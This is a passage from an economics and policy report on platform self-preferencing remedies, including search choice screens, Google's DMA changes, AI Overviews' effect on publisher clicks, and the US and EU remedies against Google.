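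Hyman and colleagues recommend that authorities simulate a remedy before imposing it and measure its effects afterwards. They know of no competition authority that does this routinely. A test of Google's pages would have to use the exact combination of units that users will see, and count visits to rivals' own sites as well as clicks on rivals' ads.

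## What the changes did for users, rivals and suppliers

Authorities rarely measure whether a remedy helped anyone, but in a few cases economists have studied which services people used after a platform changed its conduct, and whether rivals or suppliers gained.

### Google Maps without the link

In January 2024, two months before the DMA's duties took effect, Google removed the link to Google Maps from the results that desktop users in the EU saw when they searched for a place. The map on the results page also no longer responded to clicks. A "directions" button still opened Google's route planner, but users who wanted to see what else was nearby had to open a map service separately.

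Pape and Rossi, in *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, used this change to test an old claim of Google's, that users can easily go elsewhere. If people had used Google Maps only because the link was there, some should have moved to Bing Maps, Apple Maps or the French service Mappy. Pape and Rossi compared 25 EU countries with up to 27 others in 2023 and 2024. They used weekly estimates of search volumes and monthly estimates of website visits, in this equation:

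ln(searches or visits) = country effect + week or month effect + γ·(1 for EU countries after January 2024, otherwise 0) + chance

γ measures how much more the EU changed than the other countries. For searches for "maps" and "Google Maps", it was about 0.21 when they used only European countries as controls, which means about 24% more searches. On the study's volumes for 2023, that is roughly six million extra searches a week, or one for every 70 people. The nuisance to users was real but small.

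Most of these people seem to have gone back to Google Maps, which is among the top two results for "maps" in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Estimated visits to the Google Maps website rose by 52% in the EU between 2023 and 2024, but they also rose by 54% elsewhere, so the increase in the EU can't simply be attributed to the change.

Rival map services gained almost nothing. Searches for Apple Maps rose by about 28%, but the increase equals only 0.175% of searches for Google Maps and is not statistically significant when weeks with no recorded searches are excluded. Traffic to Bing Maps did not rise and may have fallen. French users searched for Mappy more often than Google Maps before the change, but searches for Mappy then declined slightly and Google Maps overtook it.

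Visits to Google Maps also became about 5% shorter, and the share of visitors who left within ten seconds rose by 16%. Some people may have pressed "directions" because it was the only button left and then found a route they did not want. Pape and Rossi also consider less worrying explanations, such as a change in the mix of visitors.

The evidence on visits is weaker than the evidence on searches. Relative to European controls, desktop visits to Google Maps rose by an estimated 13%, but the margin of error runs from a 7% fall to a 37% rise. A large loss for Google Maps is therefore unlikely, but a gain is possible. Pape and Rossi also found that visits arriving from search results rose by more than a third. Semrush, which supplied the traffic data, partly infers such visits from search volumes, so this may be the increase in searches measured a second time. The control group includes Norway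 and Iceland, which belong to the European Economic Area, so the estimates are slightly too low if Google removed the links there too.

Google removed its own link without adding one for rivals, so the study measures only the effect of removing favouritism. Pape and Rossi suggest that a choice screen for map services might have done more, and there is evidence on how such screens work for search engines.

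### Search engine choice in Europe, Russia and Turkey

Europe's search choice screen resulted from the Android case. In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because Google required phone makers that wanted its app store to install Google Search and the Chrome browser. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a slightly reduced fine of about €4.1 billion. It accepted that people tend to stay with preinstalled apps, and that Google had not shown that quality or preference alone explained this.

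From March 2020, new Android phones and tablets in Europe showed four search engines during set-up. The one the user picked appeared in the home-screen search box and became the default in Chrome. Russia and Turkey had also acted against Google's contracts with phone makers but chose different remedies. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, compared the three remedies using monthly market shares from StatCounter, which counts visits to more than two million websites. They used other countries as controls.

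| | European Economic Area | Russia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Choice screen | Choice screen | Phone makers free to choose the default |
| Devices | New Android devices | New and existing Android devices | New Android devices |
| In force from | March 2020 | April 2017 | January 2020 |
| Fall in Google's share of mobile search | Less than 1 percentage point | More than 10 points | More than 10 points |

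The exact figures are uncertain. In a 2023 version of the study, the estimates were just under 2 points for Europe, 7 for Russia and 12 for Turkey. Europe was also the lowest of the three in that version.

Part of the gap arises because a smaller share of users saw the European screen. A phone bought in 2019 never showed it, whereas Russian users saw theirs after a system update. In the 2023 version, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that putting the European screen on every Android device would have cut Google's share by about 3 percentage points, still much less than the fall in Russia.

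Russia also had Yandex, a search engine that many people already knew and could compete with Google on quality. In most European countries, Google had no rival as strong. Russia's choice screen had only three options, Google, Yandex and Mail.ru.

Turkey's competition authority ordered Google to let phone makers install a rival search engine as the default, rather than requiring it to ask users to choose. When Google's first revised contracts fell short, the authority imposed a daily fine of 0.05% of the company's Turkish turnover, and Google submitted acceptable contracts about two months later. The new contracts gave Yandex a reason to make deals with phone makers, and in May 2020 it announced that it had become the default on Huawei phones.

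The Turkish estimate may include the effects of other events. American export restrictions had kept Google's apps off new Huawei phones since 2019, so Huawei needed another search engine anyway. Google also removed its shopping unit from Turkish results after a separate case in 2020, which could have made its search engine less useful.

European phone makers were free to drop Google Search too, but Google began charging them for its other apps and offered to pay them for installing Search and Chrome. Decarolis and colleagues suspect that these payments kept Google Search on the phones. Google gave up a contractual restriction but used money to keep much of the restriction's effect, as Apple did with payment links.

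### The auction for places on the screen

At first, Google auctioned the places on its European choice screen. Every quarter, in each country, search engines bid the amount they would pay each time a user picked them. The three highest bidders appeared beside Google and paid the fourth-highest bid per pick.

*Choice Screen Auctions* (Ostrovsky, 2020) showed that charging search engines per installation favoured those that made the most money from each user, even if few people wanted them. Suppose a privacy-minded search engine earns €2 from each new user, and 10% of the people who see it choose it. A rival that shows many ads earns €5 per user, but only 2% choose it. If both pay per installation, the rival can bid up to €5 and the privacy-minded engine only €2, so the rival wins the place on the choice screen. If they paid each time they appeared on the screen, the privacy-minded engine could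 bid €0.20 (10% of €2) and the rival only €0.10 (2% of €5).

The auction therefore gave Google weaker competitors than a fairer screen would have. Like the shopping auction, it also made rivals pay Google for users whom the remedy was supposed to free. DuckDuckGo, Ecosia, Qwant and two other search engines protested in an open letter in October 2020.

In September 2021, after talks with the Commission, Google made places on the choice screen free and listed up to twelve search engines. The five most popular in each country, including Google, appeared at the top in random order. The largest rival was now much more likely to be on the screen, but Decarolis and colleagues found no matching fall in Google's share. Ecosia and Yandex did not gain more in countries where they made the top five than where they did not.

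Yahoo never won a place on the auction-based screen, yet its estimated gain from that screen was 0.1 percentage points, larger than DuckDuckGo's. Something other than the screen must have caused Yahoo's gain, so the study cannot reliably detect effects of a tenth of a point. A free screen may have helped small rivals by amounts that mattered to them, but it did not noticeably weaken Google.

### Why most people choose Google again

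A field experiment in the United States helps to explain why the European screen did so little. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 desktop users and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for about ten weeks. At the start, 96% of them used Google for most searches. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, and the table shows how the Google users responded:

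| What the researchers asked Google users to do | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine | 1.2% chose Bing | Not applicable |
| Use Bing for 14 days for $10, then choose | 58% switched | 33% of those who switched chose to keep Bing |
| Use Bing for two days for $10, with no later instructions | 81% switched | 46% of those who switched were still using Bing after two months |

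Almost everyone who had to choose without having tried Bing chose Google. About 19% of everyone offered the payment (33% of 58%) chose to stay with Bing after using it for two weeks, and most of them said it was better than they had expected. Allcott and colleagues conclude that a search engine is an *experience good*, which people can judge only by using it.

People in the two-day group got no reminder to switch back, and many stayed with Bing for months. Of those who stayed, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or were too lazy. Defaults therefore keep people who do not pay attention from switching, and stop others from finding out that they might like something else.

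The researchers also tested how people react to worse results. For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension reversed the order of its ordinary results. These users noticed and rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only about 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance. In the theory section's model of bias, competition restrains a platform only if users leave when results get worse. Few left here, although the estimate is imprecise and the fall could be as large as 9 points.

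Allcott and colleagues then used the experiment to simulate policies for American desktop search. Their model has only Google and Bing, so one gains whatever the other loses. Consumer surplus is what people gain from the service, in dollars per person per year:

| Policy | Change in Bing's share | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when Chrome is installed | +1.3 points | Modest gain |
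| Bing as the default in every browser | +39 points | −$73 |
| Bing as the default, followed later by a choice screen | +15 points | Almost none |
| No inertia and no mistaken beliefs about quality | +13 points | +$6 |

When a choice screen appears on the first day, people have to judge rivals they have never tried. Making Bing the default everywhere forces many people to use a search engine they like much less. If Bing is the default at first and the choice screen comes later, people can try Bing and then go back, so Google loses users while consumers lose almost nothing on average. This approach would be worth testing, but an authority would have to pick the rival that gets the trial period, which is hard to defend when several small search engines want it.

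These simulations assume that behaviour in a paid experiment carries over to everyday life. The sample was richer and better educated than the American population. The experiment left out phones, where switching may be harder. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft, and one had consulted for Google in litigation.

Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, reaches a similar view of choice screens from theory. He finds that a dominant company's defaults usually hurt consumers, but that smaller rivals' defaults can encourage those rivals to invest and enter the market. A choice screen that abolishes all defaults would remove that incentive. Yandex's deal with Huawei is an example of a smaller rival's default.

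### Browser choice under the DMA

The DMA extended choice screens to browsers, which matter for search because each browser has its own default search engine. Apple began showing European iPhone users a list of browsers in March 2024, and the Commission opened an inquiry into the design that month. Apple then agreed to show the list again to people who had kept Safari and to put the browser they chose in Safari's place on the home screen. The Commission closed the inquiry in April 2025.

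Small browsers reported rapid growth soon after the choice screens appeared. These figures call for the same caution as the 28% rise in searches for Apple Maps, because a browser with 1% of the market could double its users and take only one percentage point from its rivals. If browsers are also experience goods, whose quality people learn by using them, a list of mostly unfamiliar names should help the browsers people already know.

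Microsoft had earlier agreed to show a browser choice screen on Windows in Europe from 2010 to 2014, but left it out of one version for more than a year. The omission affected about 15 million users and led to a €561 million fine. A study that assumed Microsoft complied throughout would have underestimated the screen's potential effect.

### Hotels and airlines after March 2024

The effect of Google's March 2024 changes on hotels and airlines is much less certain than the effect on map services. The 30% fall that Google publicised is the largest that businesses reported, and it covers only free clicks. A hotel that lost 30% of its free clicks might have won back some of the bookings through ads or people who typed in its web address.

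The International Center for Law & Economics argues that Google's changes benefited intermediaries at the expense of smaller players such as hotels. This is plausible because the March 2024 page gave comparison sites new units. Google's November 2024 hotel test gives the claim less support because intermediaries gained almost no traffic, but the test used a plainer page than most people saw.

Pape and Rossi independently found no significant change in visits to Google's search engine in 2024, on desktop computers or phones. Europeans did not abandon Google Search because of the new layout, so any free clicks that hotels and airlines lost must have gone mostly to other places on Google's pages, including ads, or not been made at all.

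Researchers could answer the question directly with the same method. They would need data on visits from every source to a large sample of hotel and airline websites, both in EU countries and in places such as Switzerland where Google kept its old page. Separate figures for free clicks, paid clicks and bookings through intermediaries would show whether suppliers lost customers or just paid more to reach them. A hotel that pays an intermediary 15% of each booking earns less when guests switch from booking directly to booking through the intermediary, even if every room is full.

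### Publishers and advertisers in France

The strongest evidence that a remedy backfired comes from the French advertising case described in the theory section, in which Google promised to share auction data with rival tools for selling publishers' ad space. Decarolis and Li compared French sites with a synthetic control, a weighted average of unaffected sites that matched them as closely as possible before the change, and estimated the effect as the gap that opened afterwards.

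The simple averages already show a large difference. They cover January 2022 to January 2023, with revenue in thousands of dollars per website:

| | France before | France after | Other countries before | Other countries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers, top 50 sites | 626 | 311 | 414 | 321 |
| Revenue, top 50 sites | 270 | 116 | 455 | 406 |
| Advertisers, top 10 news sites | 862 | 342 | 260 | 207 |
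| Revenue, top 10 news sites | 340 | 117 | 248 | 206 |

Revenue at the top 50 French sites fell by 57%, compared with 11% elsewhere. France tracked its synthetic control until the deadline of 30 June 2022 and then diverged from it.

Decarolis and Li attribute the fall to Google's dominance of the tools advertisers use to buy space, which the settlement left alone. Publishers choose the tool that sells their space, but the outcome also depends on these buying tools. In 2017 Google started Project Poirot, which systematically reduced the bids its advertisers sent to rival selling tools. More than 99% of campaigns on one of Google's main buying tools used Poirot by default.

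Suppose an advertiser would pay €2 for a space sold through Google's tool, but its software bids only €1.50 for the same space through a rival. Better data may lead the publisher to switch to the rival and then receive lower bids. Advertisers reach fewer of the sites they want, and some leave. Google also has less reason to attract publishers, because it earns less from those who use a rival's selling tool.

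Decarolis and Li modeled this mechanism to estimate how several remedies affect the combined surplus of French publishers and advertisers. The data-sharing promise lowered the surplus by 0.15%. If the settlement had also narrowed the gap between Google's tools and rival tools for advertisers by as little as 0.30%, the surplus would have risen. Selling off Google's tool would have lowered it by 2.89% if the sale helped only publishers, and raised it only if the sale narrowed the advertisers' gap by more than 5.49%.

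The mechanism in the model probably explains only a small part of what happened to French websites. Surplus and revenue are different measures, but a 0.15% loss of surplus is tiny beside a 57% fall in revenue. France also held presidential and parliamentary elections between April and June 2022, which may have lifted news sites' revenue just before the deadline. The parallel movement before June counts against the election explanation, though that check covers only about six months of data.

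The study nevertheless weakens the case that the settlement helped publishers. Revenue and the number of advertisers fell much further in France than elsewhere, but they should have held up better there if sharing data had made the market more competitive.

### Amazon's logistics in Italy

The same reasoning applies to Amazon's delivery service, which merchants choose but which also affects shoppers. In December 2021 the Italian competition authority fined Amazon €1.128 billion for favouring merchants who used its logistics service, Fulfillment by Amazon. According to Lombardi's *The Italian Competition Authority’s Decision in the Amazon Logistics Case*, the authority objected to benefits that merchants could get only by using the service, including the Prime label, which marks offers for Amazon's subscribers. The authority ordered Amazon to offer the benefits to every merchant who met fair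 delivery standards.

Manne (2022), in *Amazon Italy's Efficiency Offense*, criticised the decision against Amazon for punishing efficiency. The rivals Amazon supposedly excluded were large carriers such as DHL, FedEx, UPS and Italy's postal service. An Italian court upheld the authority's findings in September 2025 (Bird & Bird, *Abuse of dominant position and self-preferencing*).

Before writing the French study with Decarolis, Muxin Li modelled a platform that sells an essential product, such as access to a marketplace, and an additional service, such as storage and delivery. The paper, *Dominating Ancillary Product Markets via Self-Preferencing*, uses Amazon's logistics as an example. When the platform favours merchants who use its own service, each new merchant is worth more to it because the merchant will probably buy both. This gives the platform a reason to charge less for access.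 Li finds that merchants gain whenever the favouritism is profitable for the platform, and that shoppers lose only if they much prefer the rival service.

By this logic, the Italian order could hurt merchants, since Amazon might raise its fees once fewer of them bought its delivery service. However, Li's data come from French advertising, and the paper has no data on Italian merchants, shoppers or carriers. In the model, the long-run harm described in the theory section can also occur if the platform drives out every rival service.

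Evidence about merchants fits the model only partly. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, Bramante studied sellers who switched to Amazon's logistics service. They became only slightly more visible and had to lower their prices, which is good for shoppers. Many also accepted lower revenue, though their profits may not have fallen, because Amazon's service may have saved them money on delivery. Still, if the platform were sharing its gains with sellers who adopted the favoured service, they should look clearly better off, and they do not.

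The Italian order could also cover both sides of the market, which the French settlement did not, and this matters for Li's argument. French publishers could move to rival tools, but advertisers' software still bid less through those tools. An Italian merchant who uses another carrier and meets the standard gets the Prime label too, so shoppers see the same promise of fast delivery and have no reason to avoid the merchant if the carrier keeps it. But if rival carriers are slower, few merchants using them will qualify and little will change.

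### Do the bans do harm, or only the badly designed ones?

Critics of the changes can point out that Europeans search more often to reach the map they want, and that French publishers earned less after a remedy meant to help them. Google's tests also suggest worse results for users, though Google designed and reported the tests itself.

Supporters reply that the remedies were badly designed. Choice screens had very different effects in Europe and Russia, which gives this argument some support. But the most successful designs depended on Yandex, a competitor that no authority could have created by redesigning a screen.

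The reply also has a weakness, since supporters can blame any remedy's failure on its design. It becomes testable only if they say beforehand which design would work and what result would prove them wrong. Decarolis and Li's two-sided remedy and the delayed choice screen are specific enough to test, but both have only been simulated.

Much of the harm arises because the DMA lets the gatekeeper choose the design. With maps, Google removed its own link instead of adding links to rivals, so users lost a shortcut and rivals gained no visibility. To help rivals, an authority would have to require equal prominence, at least where a credible rival exists. France would have been a good place to try this, because before 2024 its users searched for Mappy more than for Google Maps. The results page could have let them open an address in either one.

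## Rival entry: AI assistants, rival stores and defaults

Google lost more users to Russia's choice screen than to Europe's, partly because many Russians already knew Yandex. If a strong rival matters that much, a new one might lead a platform to favour itself less even without regulatory intervention, as the model in the theory section predicts.

The effects of entry and scrutiny are hard to separate because the two often arrive together and influence each other. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four weeks after the DMA entered into force. Apple opened European iPhones to rival app stores because the DMA required it, and the judge in the US search case chose milder remedies partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google. The most useful cases are those where either entry or scrutiny was largely absent.

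### Steam's lower fees in 2018

Steam, owned by Valve, is the largest online shop for PC games. It took 30% of sales until 30 November 2018, when Valve announced lower fees for bestsellers: 25% on a game's revenue between $10 million and $50 million, and 20% above that. Four days later, Epic Games announced a rival shop that would take 12%.

Competition probably led Valve to cut its fees. Epic had kept Fortnite off Steam, and that autumn Activision and Bethesda sold big new games through their own software instead of Steam. The European Commission was investigating Valve at the time, but over restrictions on buying games across borders, not over fees. Valve made the cut before Epic's shop opened, so it was responding to large publishers leaving or to the prospect of a rival, not to sales already lost to Epic's shop.

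Under its new fees, Steam took $15 million from a game that earned $60 million, down from $18 million. Epic would have taken $7.2 million. Steam still took $1.5 million from a game that earned $5 million.

In 2021, Apple and Google halved their commission for small developers but kept 30% for most sales by large ones. A company that fears losing business has reason to cut prices for the customers who can leave, while one that fears lawmakers and judges may prefer to help the many small firms that attract sympathy, which also costs less. Who gets the discount is therefore a useful clue to whether competition or legal and political pressure led to it, though a handful of fee cuts can't establish a rule.

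Valve kept Steam's fees the same after Epic opened its store. Epic's PC customers spent $255 million on other companies' games in 2024, down from $310 million in 2023, while outside estimates put Steam's yearly sales at many times that. Microsoft, whose PC store was also small, matched Epic's 12% fee for games in 2021. Similarly, Google, the smallest of the three big cloud providers, was the first of them to drop exit fees.

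Steam's fees concern access. Valve sells few games of its own, so the case provides little evidence about whether a rival makes a platform's rankings fairer.

### Rival stores on European iPhones

AltStore PAL opened on European iPhones in April 2024, and Epic's store followed in August. Apple let developers use such stores only if they accepted new terms, which included a €0.50 fee for each user's first installation of an app each year, beyond the first million. The developer of a free app with three million European users would owe about €1 million a year, so leaving the App Store could cost more than staying.

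The stores have remained small. Epic aimed for 100 million mobile installations by the end of 2024 and reached 29 million, a figure that includes Android phones worldwide. MacPaw, a Ukrainian software company, closed its European iPhone store, Setapp Mobile, in February 2026, citing Apple's complex and changing terms.

Apple's European fee cuts followed the Commission's deadlines, and there is little sign that Apple was losing developers to other stores. Competition fits better as an explanation for Apple's decision to allow emulators, apps that run old console games, in its App Store worldwide on 5 April 2024. Twelve days later the rival store AltStore opened with an emulator, Delta, as its main attraction. But the US Department of Justice had sued Apple two weeks before the change, partly for holding back other kinds of app, so scrutiny could also have played a part.

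### Google's answer to ChatGPT

ChatGPT was a strong new rival to Google in search. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of its release, The New York Times reported. Magi, an internal project to bring generative AI into search, eventually became AI Overviews, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the remedies decision in *United States v. Google*.

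An *AI Overview* is a summary of search results written by one of Google's Gemini models, which usually appears above the links. Google made these summaries standard for American users in May 2024 and began to do so in the EU in early 2025. *AI Mode*, which Google added in 2025, replaces the list of links with a conversation.

Google had been putting short answers above its links for a decade before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT probably sped up a change that was already under way. It also changed what users could expect. A chatbot can say how long to boil an egg without listing websites, which makes a search engine that only shows links look worse. The obvious response is for the search engine to answer the question on its own page.

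### What AI Overviews did to clicks

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

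The difference remained after the researchers controlled for query length and type. But Google tends to show summaries for simple questions, which may need no click anyway. And because the researchers collected the result pages in April, some may have differed from what people saw in March.

An experiment avoids the first problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and installed an extension in their browsers. For a random group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Google tried to show a summary in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on unpaid results, and people for whom the extension hid it made 0.61:

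(0.61 − 0.38) / 0.61 ≈ 38% fewer clicks

Across all searches, that is about one lost click in every ten (0.42 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10). In a revised version, the fall was 39.8%. The effect came mainly from summaries at the very top of the page. Other websites lost visits, but clicks on Google's ads did not change.

Google told the American court that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied, and that searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the launch. Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches or in how people rated them, though their experiment was probably too small to detect a 2% rise. Google's national figure could also have other causes. Agarwal and Sen tested Google's claim that the remaining clicks are worth more to websites. Visitors who had seen a summary stayed no longer on the sites they opened and were just as likely to leave immediately.

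The effect on a single large website was smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. Google did not show AI Overviews by default in the main German and French markets in 2024. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

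About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits from search fell by about 14% (5.45 / 0.40). The true figure is probably lower, because Google introduced the summaries in other countries during 2024. Even 14% is well below the experiment's 38%, partly because Google showed fewer summaries in 2024 and the 38% applies only to searches that triggered one.

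Publishers' losses are harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. That period began seven months before ChatGPT launched and two years before AI Overviews did, so neither can explain all of the fall. People who ask a chatbot also search less, which reduces visits to publishers regardless of what Google shows on its results page.

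### Did a new rival increase favouritism?

Google gives its own AI Overviews the best place on the page, and they reduce clicks on other sites' links. Agarwal and Sen think this may raise self-preferencing concerns, though they stress that their experiment does not establish a breach of the law. Google says the summaries are part of search and help people find useful pages.

On the evidence so far, competition from AI companies made Google keep more users on its own page. In the theory section's model, bias drives users away because it makes results worse, but here users may want the favoured service, or at least not mind it. When the extension hid the summaries, people were as satisfied as before and searched as often. Google can therefore take these clicks from other sites without losing users, and a rival does very little to restrain that kind of favouritism.

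The experiment cannot show whether Google needed AI Overviews to keep its users. It lasted two weeks and included only people who already used Google as their main search engine, so it left out anyone who had moved to ChatGPT. If many more would have left without the summaries, Google had a good competitive reason to introduce them, and publishers would have lost some of those visits to chatbots anyway.

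### How AI rivals shaped the American remedy

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the exclusive default. No witness at the trial had described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearings did. In his September 2025 opinion, Judge Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case".

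The remedy's ban on exclusive deals covers the Gemini app as well as search. Google may not require phone makers to carry Gemini to get the Play store, and its payments for default placement may not depend on keeping that placement for more than a year. Rivals that qualify, including AI companies, can get some of Google's search data and buy its search results. In December 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia limited the AI products covered to those that mainly answer questions on a wide range of topics, which excludes the AI features in Gmail and Photos. It said companies such as OpenAI should have no trouble renewing their eligibility each year.

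In other respects, AI competition made the remedy milder. The government wanted the order to last up to ten years, but Judge Mehta chose six because he thought new technology would do more to change the market than a long decree. He rejected a forced sale of the Chrome browser because Google had not used it to impose the illegal restrictions. He let Google keep paying for default placement because a ban would hurt the companies that receive the money.

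The government had also asked for a ban on self-preferencing, including any better treatment of Google's own search and AI products on Android. It warned that Google might use its control of Android if it could no longer use exclusive contracts. Judge Mehta refused, mainly because he had never found that Google broke the law by favouring its own products. He added that AI companies commonly promote their models through products they already own. Meta puts its AI in Instagram and WhatsApp, and Microsoft puts Copilot in Edge and Bing.

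That comparison is weaker than it looks because none of those companies has Google's position in search. A practice that helps a newcomer find users can help a monopolist exclude rivals. Brennan (2025), in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*, argues that Google is exceptionally well placed to turn its search monopoly into dominance in AI. Judge Mehta acknowledged the risk of evasion and said he could change the order if Google's compliance became a problem.

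Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to pause some of the remedies. *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) cites "intense competition" from established companies and start-ups. The federal government and a group of states appealed on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026).

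In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), the US Department of Justice focuses its appeal on payments for default placement. It does not try to revive the ban on self-preferencing. The states argue that without a ban on these payments, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the profits of its past conduct, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

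### Equal access for AI assistants on Android

The European Commission, by contrast, worried that Google would carry its advantage in search and Android into the new market for AI assistants. On 16 July 2026 it adopted two binding decisions under the DMA, one on Android and one on search data.

| Question | American court | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| May Google favour its own AI on Android? | Yes, outside its contracts with partners | Not in 11 listed features |
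| Can AI rivals get Google's search data? | Yes, if they qualify | Yes, if they qualify |
| May Google pay for default placement? | Yes, without exclusivity | The two decisions do not cover it |
| How long do the data-sharing rules last? | Six years | As long as Google Search falls under the DMA |

The Android decision covers the functions that an assistant needs to be useful. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers, describes them. Saying "Hey Google" wakes Google's assistant even when the phone's screen is off, but a rival that the user has installed cannot respond to its own name in the same way. Gemini can also open a shopping list in the background and order each item in a supermarket's app, which rivals cannot do. About 60% of European mobile users have Android phones.

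Google must open these features to rivals free of charge, and they must work as well for rivals as for Gemini. Most must be ready by 1 August 2027, nearly five years after ChatGPT's release. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their names at once.

Judge Mehta had looked at one of the same questions and concluded that AICore, the Android software that runs Google's small on-device model, did not stop other models from using the phone's AI chips. The Commission goes further and asks that rivals' models be able to run under the same conditions as Google's, for example when the app is in the background.

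Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, criticises the final measures as weaker than the draft of April 2026. Google may require rivals to be certified before using five of the features, including control of other apps and access to data stored on the phone. The commentary points out that these are among the features an assistant needs most, and that the Commission told Apple in an earlier decision that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit. Google will also publish fewer progress reports, so rivals will find it harder to notice problems.

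The certification carries a real risk of delay, because Google sets the detailed criteria and approves any outside certifier. There is a good reason for it, though, because an assistant that can operate a banking app can do more damage than one that only answers questions. The Commission has limited Google's discretion by requiring it to consult on the criteria, decide each application within four weeks and add no further commercial conditions.

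The commentary also notes that the final list no longer includes proactive suggestions, such as showing a flight number when a friend asks for it. This point matters less because the Commission's description of another feature, context-aware intelligence, covers such suggestions.

### Sharing search data

The second decision concerns data on what people search for and click on, which Google uses to improve its results. The DMA has required Google to offer anonymised search data to other search engines since March 2024. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data, Google's first version removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, and hardly anyone used it. As with Apple's payment links, Google met its duty in a way that was almost useless to rivals.

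Under the new rules, a chatbot with a search function can apply for Google's search data if it has at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU and either two years of service there or, for a newer company, more than €50 million in investment. Google may charge roughly what it costs to prepare and deliver the data, plus a reasonable return. It must remove rare words and very long queries, and each user in the data must belong to a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language. Rivals may use the data to improve their search services but not to train general-purpose AI models.

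Data sharing is due to start in January 2027, though Google has appealed. The privacy rules also matter for competition because they may remove data on unusual queries, where a small search engine most needs help. A small engine sees "weather Paris" often enough to learn from its own users, but may see a question about a rare spare part only once. How much of the data on unusual queries remains will be clear only once rivals have worked with it.

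### Has favouritism moved to AI answers?

Google launched AI Overviews first in the United States, in May 2024, where no rule on rankings applied. The DMA therefore cannot be the main reason for the product, although the timing in Europe looks like displacement, because AI Overviews arrived there about a year after Google removed some of its own travel and map features to comply with the DMA.

European websites can still end up in the same position. Google's September 2026 redesign gives rival travel and comparison sites more space, but a summary above them could take many of the clicks this space was meant to provide. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the feature, Google does not publish the rules for when a summary appears, so outsiders have to infer them from large numbers of searches.

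Researchers could test for displacement by running the same hotel, flight and product searches in Europe and the United States before and after September 2026. If summaries became more common for those searches in Europe but not in the United States, and other kinds of search showed no such gap, Google would probably be shifting its favouritism in response to the order. No published study appears to have done this.

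The July 2026 decision on Google Search covers nine services, and AI answers are not among them. The Commission's test for a separate service gives mixed results for AI answers. AI Overviews draw on websites in general, so they look like search engine output. AI Mode lets people do more than search, which the Commission treated as a sign of a separate service in the case of hotels. The decision would be easier to apply if Google placed its own hotel or flight service inside an AI answer, because the decision already covers both.

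Even a broad reading of Article 6(5) might not help publishers, because it protects services similar to Google's own. A chatbot with a search function is arguably similar to AI Mode, but a newspaper article is not. Publishers have to rely on other tools, such as the competition case the Commission opened in December 2025 into Google's use of their content for AI answers. The British CMA has also proposed letting them keep their content out of Google's AI summaries.

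Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out of Google's summaries would bring many visitors back. A newspaper can withdraw its articles, but Google can still write a summary from other sources and place it above the newspaper's link. Publishers that stay in also gain little, since links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. The two suggest making links to sources more prominent and having authorities judge designs by whether people click.

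## Scrutiny as a permanent instrument

Most of the changes platforms made followed a particular complaint, fine or deadline. Between cases, someone still has to watch rankings and fees in case a platform reverses its concessions. Standing scrutiny needs conduct that outsiders can observe, a benchmark for fair treatment, a sanction that quickly follows a breach, and lasting attention. The American oil and airline industries and British electricity offer evidence on how far such pressure can work.

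### Oil prices and television news

During the 1979 oil crisis, the US government no longer controlled the prices of some fuels, but oil companies had reason to fear that it would step in again. In *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, Erfle and McMillan (1990) tested whether this fear held prices down. They measured political pressure by how much television covered the energy crisis, and compared the prices of the major domestic companies with those of less visible ones.

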